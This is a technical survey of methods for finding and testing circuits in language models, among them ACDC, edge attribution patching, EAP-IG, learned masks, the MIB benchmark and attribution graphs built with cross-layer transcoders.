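One can check a circuit by looking for the prompts on which it differs most from the model, instead of averaging over prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three tasks, pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts per task. It runs each circuit on all million pairs, with activations outside the circuit taken from the counterfactual prompt, and calculates the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

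| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Comparing years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the outputs listed for the worst pairs. For one prompt about years, the model and the circuit have the same top two tokens with almost the same logits, yet the divergence is 5.13. If the divergence describes only those outputs, it should be close to zero. The outputs are therefore better evidence of failure than the size of the divergence.

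The circuit clearly fails on some prompts in the Mary and John task. After "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", GPT-2 small strongly favours "Erica", but with several counterfactual prompts, the circuit's top token is "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, so the researchers suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This doesn't explain the other four, which involve a basketball. In all ten, the recipient has a name usually given to women, while the counterfactual prompt contains only names usually given to men, so gender could explain the pattern as well as romance does.

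The circuit for comparing years did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. Most of these had a late start year, such as 1694, paired with a counterfactual year ending in 01. Few answers are valid after 94 and nearly all are valid after 01, so a large divergence is unsurprising.

This search let the place and object differ between the two prompts, while the original tests of the Mary and John circuit kept them the same. The researchers defend the looser pairing as fair because, on the published account, the circuit does not depend on the place or object. When they restored the original pairing, the average divergence fell, but the worst case was still 15 standard deviations above the mean. In such cases the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or produced a name from the counterfactual prompt.

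They also calculated how many samples are needed to put an upper bound on rare failures. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with a probability of 99.9%, takes about 31,000 samples. Random sampling cannot bound the failure on the single worst input.

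### What a report of a circuit should state

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their test precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. To interpret the 87% score for the Mary and John circuit, a reader needs to know the six choices behind it, the prompts used for the means, the order of averaging, and that the MLP layers kept running. If a report doesn't say whether the test used nodes or edges, someone repeating the test could get a score above 100%.

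The report should give the average, the spread across prompts, and the worst cases. It should also state the largest completeness gap found and how hard the researchers searched for it. If they interpret the components, they should say which interpretations they tested on other text.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) examines how four models choose between a person and a thing after prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the". For each model, the researchers chose the smallest circuit they found that reached 85% faithfulness. These circuits contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other three models. Random circuits of the same size were about 86 to 94 percentage points less faithful. Three searches on different samples of prompts found nearly the same edges. Removing the 20 top-ranked edges brought faithfulness below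 10% in every model, and a new search that excluded the circuit's edges found no strong backup circuit.

They also tested the circuits on a different set of sentences, with names instead of ordinary nouns as answers. GPT-2 small was still right 86% of the time, but its circuit was right only 5% of the time. The other three circuits also did much worse than their models. Punzo and colleagues had kept only the 45–50% of prompt pairs on which a model made the expected choice both times, and they state that the circuits do not explain the models' mistakes.

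## Finding circuits automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, using each round of path patching to decide what to patch next. Programs can now do that search. The researcher still has to choose the behaviour, prompts, measure and node size, and work out what each component does after the program returns a set of edges.

### Testing one edge after another

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, follows the manual procedure closely:

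1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and save every activation.
2. Start with the full graph and visit its nodes in order, from the logits back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, replace what the edge carries with its counterfactual value and run the model on the clean prompts. Edges removed earlier stay replaced.
4. If the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
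5. Go on to the next node that still has an outgoing edge.

A component without outgoing edges cannot affect the answer, so ACDC does not need to test the edges into it. In GPT-2 small, Khadka needed 4,383 runs of the model to find a circuit for comparing years and 11,918 for the Mary and John task. Testing every edge would take over 32,000 runs.

The threshold $\tau$ limits the loss from each removal, but these losses add up. With a threshold of 0.00063, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-160M whose KL divergence from the full model was 0.28, over 400 times the threshold. No value of $\tau$ is correct in itself, and a smaller one gives a circuit that keeps more edges and matches the full model more closely.

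The order of the tests matters because each one depends on the earlier removals. If two edges do the same job, ACDC removes the first one it tests and then has to keep the other, so it misses the backup route. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on one task. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the correct answer less likely. When they measured logit difference, ACDC never recovered the negative name movers, since removing those heads improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

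### Estimating every edge from gradients

Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these thousands of runs with a calculation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. If $s$ is the sender, $v$ the receiver and $LD$ the logit difference, the estimated effect of damaging the edge is

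$$\Delta LD \approx \left(o_s^{\text{counterfactual}} - o_s^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial x_v} .$$

The first factor is the change in what the edge carries. The second is the gradient at the receiver's input on the clean run, which measures how fast the logit difference would respond to a small change there. Their product is the first-order term of a Taylor series, so it is exact only if the response is linear.

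One run on each prompt gives the changes in all 157 outputs of GPT-2 small, and one backward pass gives the gradients at all 445 inputs. Each of the 32,491 edge scores is then the dot product of an output's change and an input's gradient. To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues kept the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

Syed and colleagues compared the results with circuits that researchers had found by hand. On two of three tasks, EAP separated the edges in those circuits from other edges better than ACDC did. This is surprising because, in a four-layer model, EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard.

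### Where gradients fail

A gradient describes the response at one point, but patching moves the activation a long way from it. Suppose an activation $a$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual:

| Output | True change | Gradient at 3 | Estimate | Average gradient at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(a, 1)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1 |
| $a^2$ | −9 | 6 | −18 | 3 | −9 |

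The output $\min(a, 1)$ is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient there gives an estimated effect of zero. Of the three points averaged, only 0.5 lies on the sloping part, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives the true effect, −1. For $a^2$, the gradient at the clean value is too steep, and the estimate is twice the real effect. Syed and colleagues found this second kind of error in the edges that EAP overrated most.

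KL divergence is an extreme case of the first problem. On the clean run, the model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is zero, its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged gradients along a path between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows integrated gradients, which earlier researchers had used to measure the importance of input tokens:

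1. Take the token embeddings of the clean prompt, $z$, and of the counterfactual prompt, $z'$.
2. Run the model on the mixtures $z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$, and compute the gradient at every receiver's input each time.
3. Average the $m$ gradients and multiply by the change in what each edge carries.

The score is

$$\left(o_s^{\text{counterfactual}} - o_s^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial LD}{\partial x_v}\right|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')} .$$

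Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much gradient computation as EAP. The mixed embeddings do not correspond to any real text, but they work with KL divergence because the model's output on them differs from its output on the clean prompt. A second version mixes the activations inside the model instead of the embeddings. It has to do this layer by layer, so it is slower in deep models.

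Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On comparing years, EAP-IG's small circuits were about 0.1 more faithful than EAP's, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. On naming a capital's country, the gap was at least 0.2. On subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are"), EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges did not work at all. They included many heads with no incoming edges and lacked the edge from the embedding to MLP layer 0. When the researchers removed the disconnected parts, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 or 200 edges.

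On the Mary and John task, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, measured by logit difference, while circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

The correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task. EAP-IG ranked the first 50 or so edges, where mistakes matter most, more accurately than EAP did, but its ranking was no more accurate overall.

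### Learning which edges to keep

Another group of methods adjusts all the edges together. Each edge from $s$ to $v$ gets a mask $m_{sv}$ between 0 and 1, and the receiver reads a mixture of clean and counterfactual values:

$$x_v = \sum_s \left[ m_{sv}\, o_s + (1 - m_{sv})\, o_s^{\text{counterfactual}} \right] .$$

Here $o_s$ is the sender's output in the masked run. Gradient descent then looks for masks that minimise

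$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}) + \lambda \sum_{s,v} m_{sv} ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. The model's own weights stay fixed. At the end, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

Rounding would cause trouble if many masks ended up near one half, so edge pruning draws each mask at random during training, from a distribution that training can shift. According to *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang et al., 2025), each draw lies between −0.1 and 1.1, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Many masks are therefore exactly 0 or 1, so the model often runs with edges fully on or off during training.

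To see what joint adjustment can find, suppose two edges carry the values $a$ and $b$, and the output is $\min(a + b, 1)$. Both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, so either edge alone is enough to produce the full output.

| Method | Score or decision for $a$ | Score or decision for $b$ | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0 | 0 | Neither |
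| EAP | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| EAP-IG | −0.5 | −0.5 | Both |
| ACDC | Removes it | Keeps it | One |
| Learned mask | Keeps one of the two | | One |

Exact patching misses both edges, as it does with any pair of interchangeable inputs, so the circuit it finds outputs 0 instead of 1. EAP-IG moves both inputs together from 0 to 1. Their sum is below 1 for the first half of that path, and there the output changes with it, so each edge gets a score of −0.5. ACDC and the mask find a circuit that works but leaves out the redundant route.

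Learned masks also have drawbacks. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) notes that edge pruning requires changing the structure of the model's code and uses extra memory. A mask also has no sign, so it does not distinguish an edge that helps the answer from one that opposes it. Training can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't contain. Conmy and colleagues ran several methods on "reset" networks as a control, and an earlier mask method had some success in making even these behave like the target when it replaced activations with zeros. ACDC was less prone to this.

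### Tracing the answer through a single run

Some methods skip interventions and break down the activations from a single run on the clean prompt. The information flow routes method (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's whole input. Its scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish a head that lowers the right answer's logit from one that raises it. The method also tracks only the values that a head moves and ignores the queries and keys.

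Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, tried to fill both gaps. Their method, UNPACK, treats both heads and MLP layers as a set of weights (attention weights or neuron activations) applied to a set of vectors. UNPACK works backwards:

1. Credit each component with its direct contribution to the answer's logit at the last position.
2. Divide a head's credit among source positions, and an MLP layer's credit among neurons, by how much each one contributed.
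3. Divide each share again among the earlier components that supplied the query, key or value, or the neuron's input.
4. Repeat until the credit reaches the token embeddings.

On 100 prompts for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, the best version of UNPACK gave the right name more credit than any other token in 97% of cases. When UNPACK followed only the keys, it did so in at most 21%. Starting from individual heads, UNPACK also recovered three known links. For example, it ranked the S-inhibition heads first among the influences on the name movers' queries.

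The method divides credit equally among queries, keys and values by convention, so the order of the shares means more than their exact sizes. Components such as MLP layers also build up large scores just because many paths run through them. Chen and colleagues recovered the known links by looking only at the kind of connection they already expected, which is harder to do for a circuit nobody has found yet. Without an intervention, the result describes how the answer arose in that run but does not test whether the model would still give that answer if a component were removed.

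### Scoring methods across circuit sizes

All of these methods need a cutoff, and one method can look better than another simply because its circuit is larger. Mueller and colleagues therefore designed MIB to score a method over many circuit sizes. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference of a circuit, $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every edge replaced, and $m(N)$ that of the full model, then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

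Let $C_k$ be the circuit a method chooses when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges. The two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk .$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that give the right answer strongly, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the model, so 0 is best. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. Two invented methods show how the scores can disagree:

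| Method | $f$ at 0% | $f$ at 10% | $f$ at 50% | $f$ at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out opposing heads | 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.29 |
| Keeps them | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The first method scores higher on CPR because its circuits outperform the full model. The second is better for explaining the whole mechanism.

CPR cannot exceed 1 plus CMD when both are measured on the same set of circuits. EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, so the two figures must come from different sets. The same edge scores can produce both sets. Selecting the highest signed scores favours edges that help the answer, while selecting the largest absolute scores also keeps edges that strongly oppose it.

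The table gives CMD for three of MIB's model-task pairs. The last column shows how well each method ranks the edges of a known circuit above other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It uses a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit.

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
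| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching on nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
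| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG with mixed inputs did best on average across all tasks and both scores. Exact patching did extremely well on GPT-2 small but much worse on Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching, which may partly explain its poor results. They also point out that the separate effects of edges may not predict what happens when many edges are removed at once, as in the example with $a$ and $b$.

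Edge methods beat node methods on CMD in almost every comparison, partly because MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges when measuring circuit size. In GPT-2 small, one head in layer 0 has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the graph, so a node circuit limited to 1% cannot contain that head. An edge circuit could include the head with only its ten most important edges. Node methods sometimes win on CPR, however. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, the node version with integrated gradients scored 1.87, while EAP-IG on edges scored 1.05.

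Both scores also give little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want, since sizes up to 2% of the edges make up only 2% of the area. A method whose circuits were useless up to that size and perfect from 5% on would still have a CMD of about 0.03, matching the best in the table. This may be one reason Bayat Makou and colleagues found a very different ranking. They compared circuits of the same size, a few per cent of the graph, on a copying task in the larger Pythia models. ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's recovered only 2–15%. The researchers took the top-ranked edges without checking that they were connected, which also puts EAP-IG at a disadvantage.

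### Combining methods and learning to search

In a 2025 shared task, teams tried to improve on MIB's results. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on prompts the teams had not seen.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG, and separately used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning. Averaging all four sets of scores worked best. Over three combinations of model and task, it raised CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. The circuits therefore promoted the right answer more strongly, but did not visibly resemble the model more closely. However, averaging only the three gradient methods lowered CPR on multiple choice from 1.15 to 0.79.

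Nikankin's team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how it selects edges. An edge may help the answer on some prompts and hurt it on others, so the sign of its average score can depend on which prompts are sampled. The team repeatedly resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose average score kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the final set with an optimisation program instead of adding the best edge at each step. On the Mary and John task, this gave a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 in all four models. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, it did much worse than ordinary EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. A third team scored complete paths instead of edges, which worked well for GPT-2 small (CMD 0.02) but badly for Qwen (0.57).

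Each of these methods must be run from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a single policy on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can remove up to 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It gets a reward for a smaller circuit and a large penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka then applied the policy to seven new behaviours, with brief extra training on each.

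The next table compares the smallest circuits from ACDC and EAP-IG that reached a faithfulness of 0.9, here based on KL divergence, with those from the policy:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: model runs | EAP-IG: edges | Policy: edges | Policy: model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Comparing years | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| Subject-verb agreement (new) | 163 | 6,590 | 700 | 440 | 2,539 |
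| Gendered pronouns (new) | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |

The policy's circuits often had a faithfulness above 0.9, so the comparison slightly disadvantages it. Still, as Khadka says, the policy doesn't find the smallest circuits or use the fewest runs. Its run counts also leave out about 600,000 runs for the original training and 40,000 for each new behaviour. ACDC also failed on the country-capital task, where its faithfulness never rose above 0.72.

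Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept ranked too low to appear in a circuit of the same size built from EAP-IG's scores alone. Removing these low-ranked edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours. Gradient scores therefore miss edges that matter, although the policy could only recover those among the top 3,000.

### Whether there is one circuit to find

A model may have more than one right circuit for a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should answer with the sixth. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the researchers made four sets of words from different frequency ranges, plus a mixed set. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which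 produced 75 circuits.

In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges, and circuits from the same frequency range overlapped more than circuits from different ranges. These patterns suggest specialisation, but the difference in overlap was much smaller than the noise. In the largest model, two circuits from the same range shared 38.5% of their combined edges, and two from different ranges shared 36.6%.

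The researchers then ran each circuit on words from the other ranges. In the 410-million-parameter model, circuits for rarer words got 96.5% of answers right on common words, and circuits for common words got 91.7% right on rarer words. The researchers also added edges that appeared for only one range to the edges common to all ranges. The added edges helped with words from other ranges 81–97% as much as with words from the range where they appeared. Swapping internal activations between prompts with rare and common words gave further evidence that the computation was the same.

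The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, the circuits for common words got 71.7% right on rare words, while those for rare words got 92.1% right on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the work on subject-verb agreement, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the gap mostly reversed.

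To check that the test could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small models to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablations showed that these two rules used different components, and the circuits found for them differed in both edges and function. The result for Pythia is therefore unlikely to be due to a weak test, though it covers only connections between whole heads and MLP layers.

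A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. A node-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge, so selecting a single edge from a layer 0 head in GPT-2 small would also keep the head's other 408 outgoing edges. These extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in the Pythia models and hid the differences between circuits.

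Overlap alone is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for capitals with one for categories (continuing "diamonds, and other" with "gems"). Of all the nodes in the two circuits combined, 58% appeared in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories.

In very small networks, researchers can list every possible explanation. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 for networks trained on logical functions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues describe. The search found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that passed interchange tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

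The same activations can fit two interpretations, even in a tiny network. Suppose a network outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One hidden unit is 1 when at least one input is on, another is 1 when both are on, and the network subtracts the second from the first. One person could say that the units compute OR and AND, and another that they count the inputs that are on, with one unit for each step of the count. Both descriptions predict the same activations on all four possible inputs, so no patching experiment on those inputs can decide between them. The two people would expect different things from a network with a third input.

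Some differences between circuits are not just noise, though. Rai and colleagues found circuits that worked on one version of a task but failed badly on another. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better way to tell such differences from noise than comparing the circuits' edges.

### Choosing a method

Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default, and MIB's results support this for most models. The best choice also depends on what the circuit is for:

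| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| First search, or a model with billions of parameters | EAP-IG on edges | Misranks some edges, so small circuits need checking |
| Small model, and the circuit should be as small as possible | ACDC | Thousands of runs, and it may drop backup routes |
| Improving a rough circuit | EAP-IG, then ACDC or a learned mask | Cannot restore edges if the first step removed them for good |
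| A few specific connections to confirm | Exact edge patching | Misses effects that need several edges removed together |
| No counterfactual prompts | UNPACK, or a mask trained on clean prompts | Does not isolate one difference between two prompts |

Syed and colleagues recommend the third option. On a task in a four-layer model, running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. If the second step learns a mask, the first step can supply the mask's starting values without deleting anything, as Mondorf and colleagues have done.

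For the last row, Seth and colleagues offer IBCircuit, a mask method, and CD-T, which splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both forward through the model. Using only clean prompts is convenient, but the resulting circuit may include whatever the model needs to produce fluent English.

With any method, one run is not enough to show that an edge belongs in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search on new samples and keeping the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Repeating the search takes little compute with EAP-IG, but their full set of searches with ACDC took about 736 GPU hours.

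## Drawing circuits with learned features instead of heads and layers

The search methods return edges between whole heads and MLP layers. An edge shows that one component affects another, but not what information passes between them. The head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks line width also links the parts of long words, so an edge into it can mean different things on different texts. Heads and layers are detailed enough for tracing where information moves, as in the Mary and John task, but too coarse when the answer depends on an intermediate idea. For example, if a model continues "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", patching could show that some MLP layers at "Dallas" matter, but not that they supply "Texas".

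Marks, Rager and colleagues built circuits from learned features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). MLP layers made this difficult, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A feature is usually a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a link between two features that runs through an MLP layer depends on all of those neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the layer with a transcoder, which takes the same input as the MLP layer and is trained to predict its output, using features that are mostly inactive on any given token. The transcoder handles the nonlinear step, so the links between its features are much simpler.

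### From a prompt to a graph

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this into a method for drawing the computation on a single prompt, called an attribution graph. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

$$a^l = \operatorname{JumpReLU}\left(x^{\mathrm{mid},l}\, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^l\right), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} a^k\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to l} .$$

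JumpReLU keeps numbers that exceed a learned threshold and sets all others to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat y^{\,l}$ and the real MLP output $y^l$, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same concept repeatedly. For an analogy about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders replaced with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept in stages, the graph doesn't show them.

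The researchers then run the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers. In an 18-layer test model, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest tokens.

The substitute model often gives a different answer from the original, which makes it a poor guide to how the original reached any particular answer. To correct this, the researchers add back the difference $y^l - \hat y^{\,l}$ at every layer and position as an "error node" for each prompt. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly, but these corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder reaches the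 answer in the same way as the original.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another's input is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $w_s^l$ at layer $l$, and feature $t$ has input weights $r_t$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_l w_s^l\, J_l\, r_t ,$$

where the sum covers the layers from $s$ up to the one before $t$. The matrix $J_l$ collects every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The same calculation gives each feature's direct effect on the output logit. Here is an invented set of edges into a feature that promotes "Austin", with a threshold of 1 and no bias:

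| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error node | | | −1.0 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 |

The sum exceeds the threshold, so the feature's activation is 3.0. Without the "Texas" feature, the sum would be 0.6 and this feature would be off. Ignoring signs, the error node accounts for 1.0 of the 5.0 units of input, so a fifth of this feature's input is unexplained. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so that fifth can't be traced back any further.

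Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers drop the signs and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

Researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes covered 87% of the input to the important nodes, and a graph of 55 nodes covered 70%. Researchers then group features by hand when they play the same role, such as three features for different uses of the word "digital" when the model only needs its first letter.

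In the last step, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They set each feature in a group to a negative multiple of its normal activation and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

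Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but hardly changed the features that promote naming a capital. Haiku then named other state capitals. When the researchers instead inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, Haiku gave words that were not capitals.

To test the middle step, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence for the two-step route than inhibition alone, because general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but they needed stronger activation.

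These tests are coarser than the graph because the researchers usually change whole groups of features at once. Ameisen and colleagues report results from whichever range of layers has the largest effect, and they hold attention patterns fixed during the intervention. When they tested pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation. Disturbing the corrected model and the original in the same way produced similar changes one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the changes became less similar with each layer after that.

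The Dallas prompt is also one of the successes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap in these graphs comes from freezing attention. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph for Haiku has edges from "Sally" features straight to the prediction of "Sally", but it omits the match on "Aunt" that made the induction head attend to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, since earlier methods could find that match. They consider their graphs essentially useless when the important step is choosing where to attend.

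Later work has filled part of the gap. Kamath and colleagues added to the graphs the pairs of features that contribute to each attention score. The research group OpenMOSS replaced both the attention and MLP layers with sparse units. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia now offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including the features that determine where each attention unit attends.

Error nodes can also hide a whole mechanism. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.

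The graphs contain only active features, so they miss cases where a feature matters because it is off. For example, features for familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know to look for the suppressed features, for instance by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

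A graph also describes only one prompt. In the graph for 36 + 59, one route combines the final 6 and 9 into a "lookup" feature that promotes answers ending in 5, while others estimate the size of the sum. Together they give 95. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit.

Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors reviewed such results in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). They describe the graphs as "execution traces" that can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but don't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Transcoders can also break up geometric structure, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. The graphs for addition contain lookup features but not the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

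Training the transcoders is also difficult outside large laboratories. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters takes over 130 terabytes, although training can work with smaller batches. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that ordinary transcoders take less compute to train and are not dramatically worse.

### Interference between weights

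Unlike activations, weights are the same on every prompt, so reading them could in principle reveal the circuits for all prompts at once. For two features at the same position, the weight is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_l w_s^l\Big) \cdot r_t ,$$

which is the edge formula without the activation or the routes through attention. It is called a virtual weight because the model never stores it.

Features far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so their vectors overlap. This overlap can produce a large virtual weight between two features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games linked it to apparently unrelated concepts.

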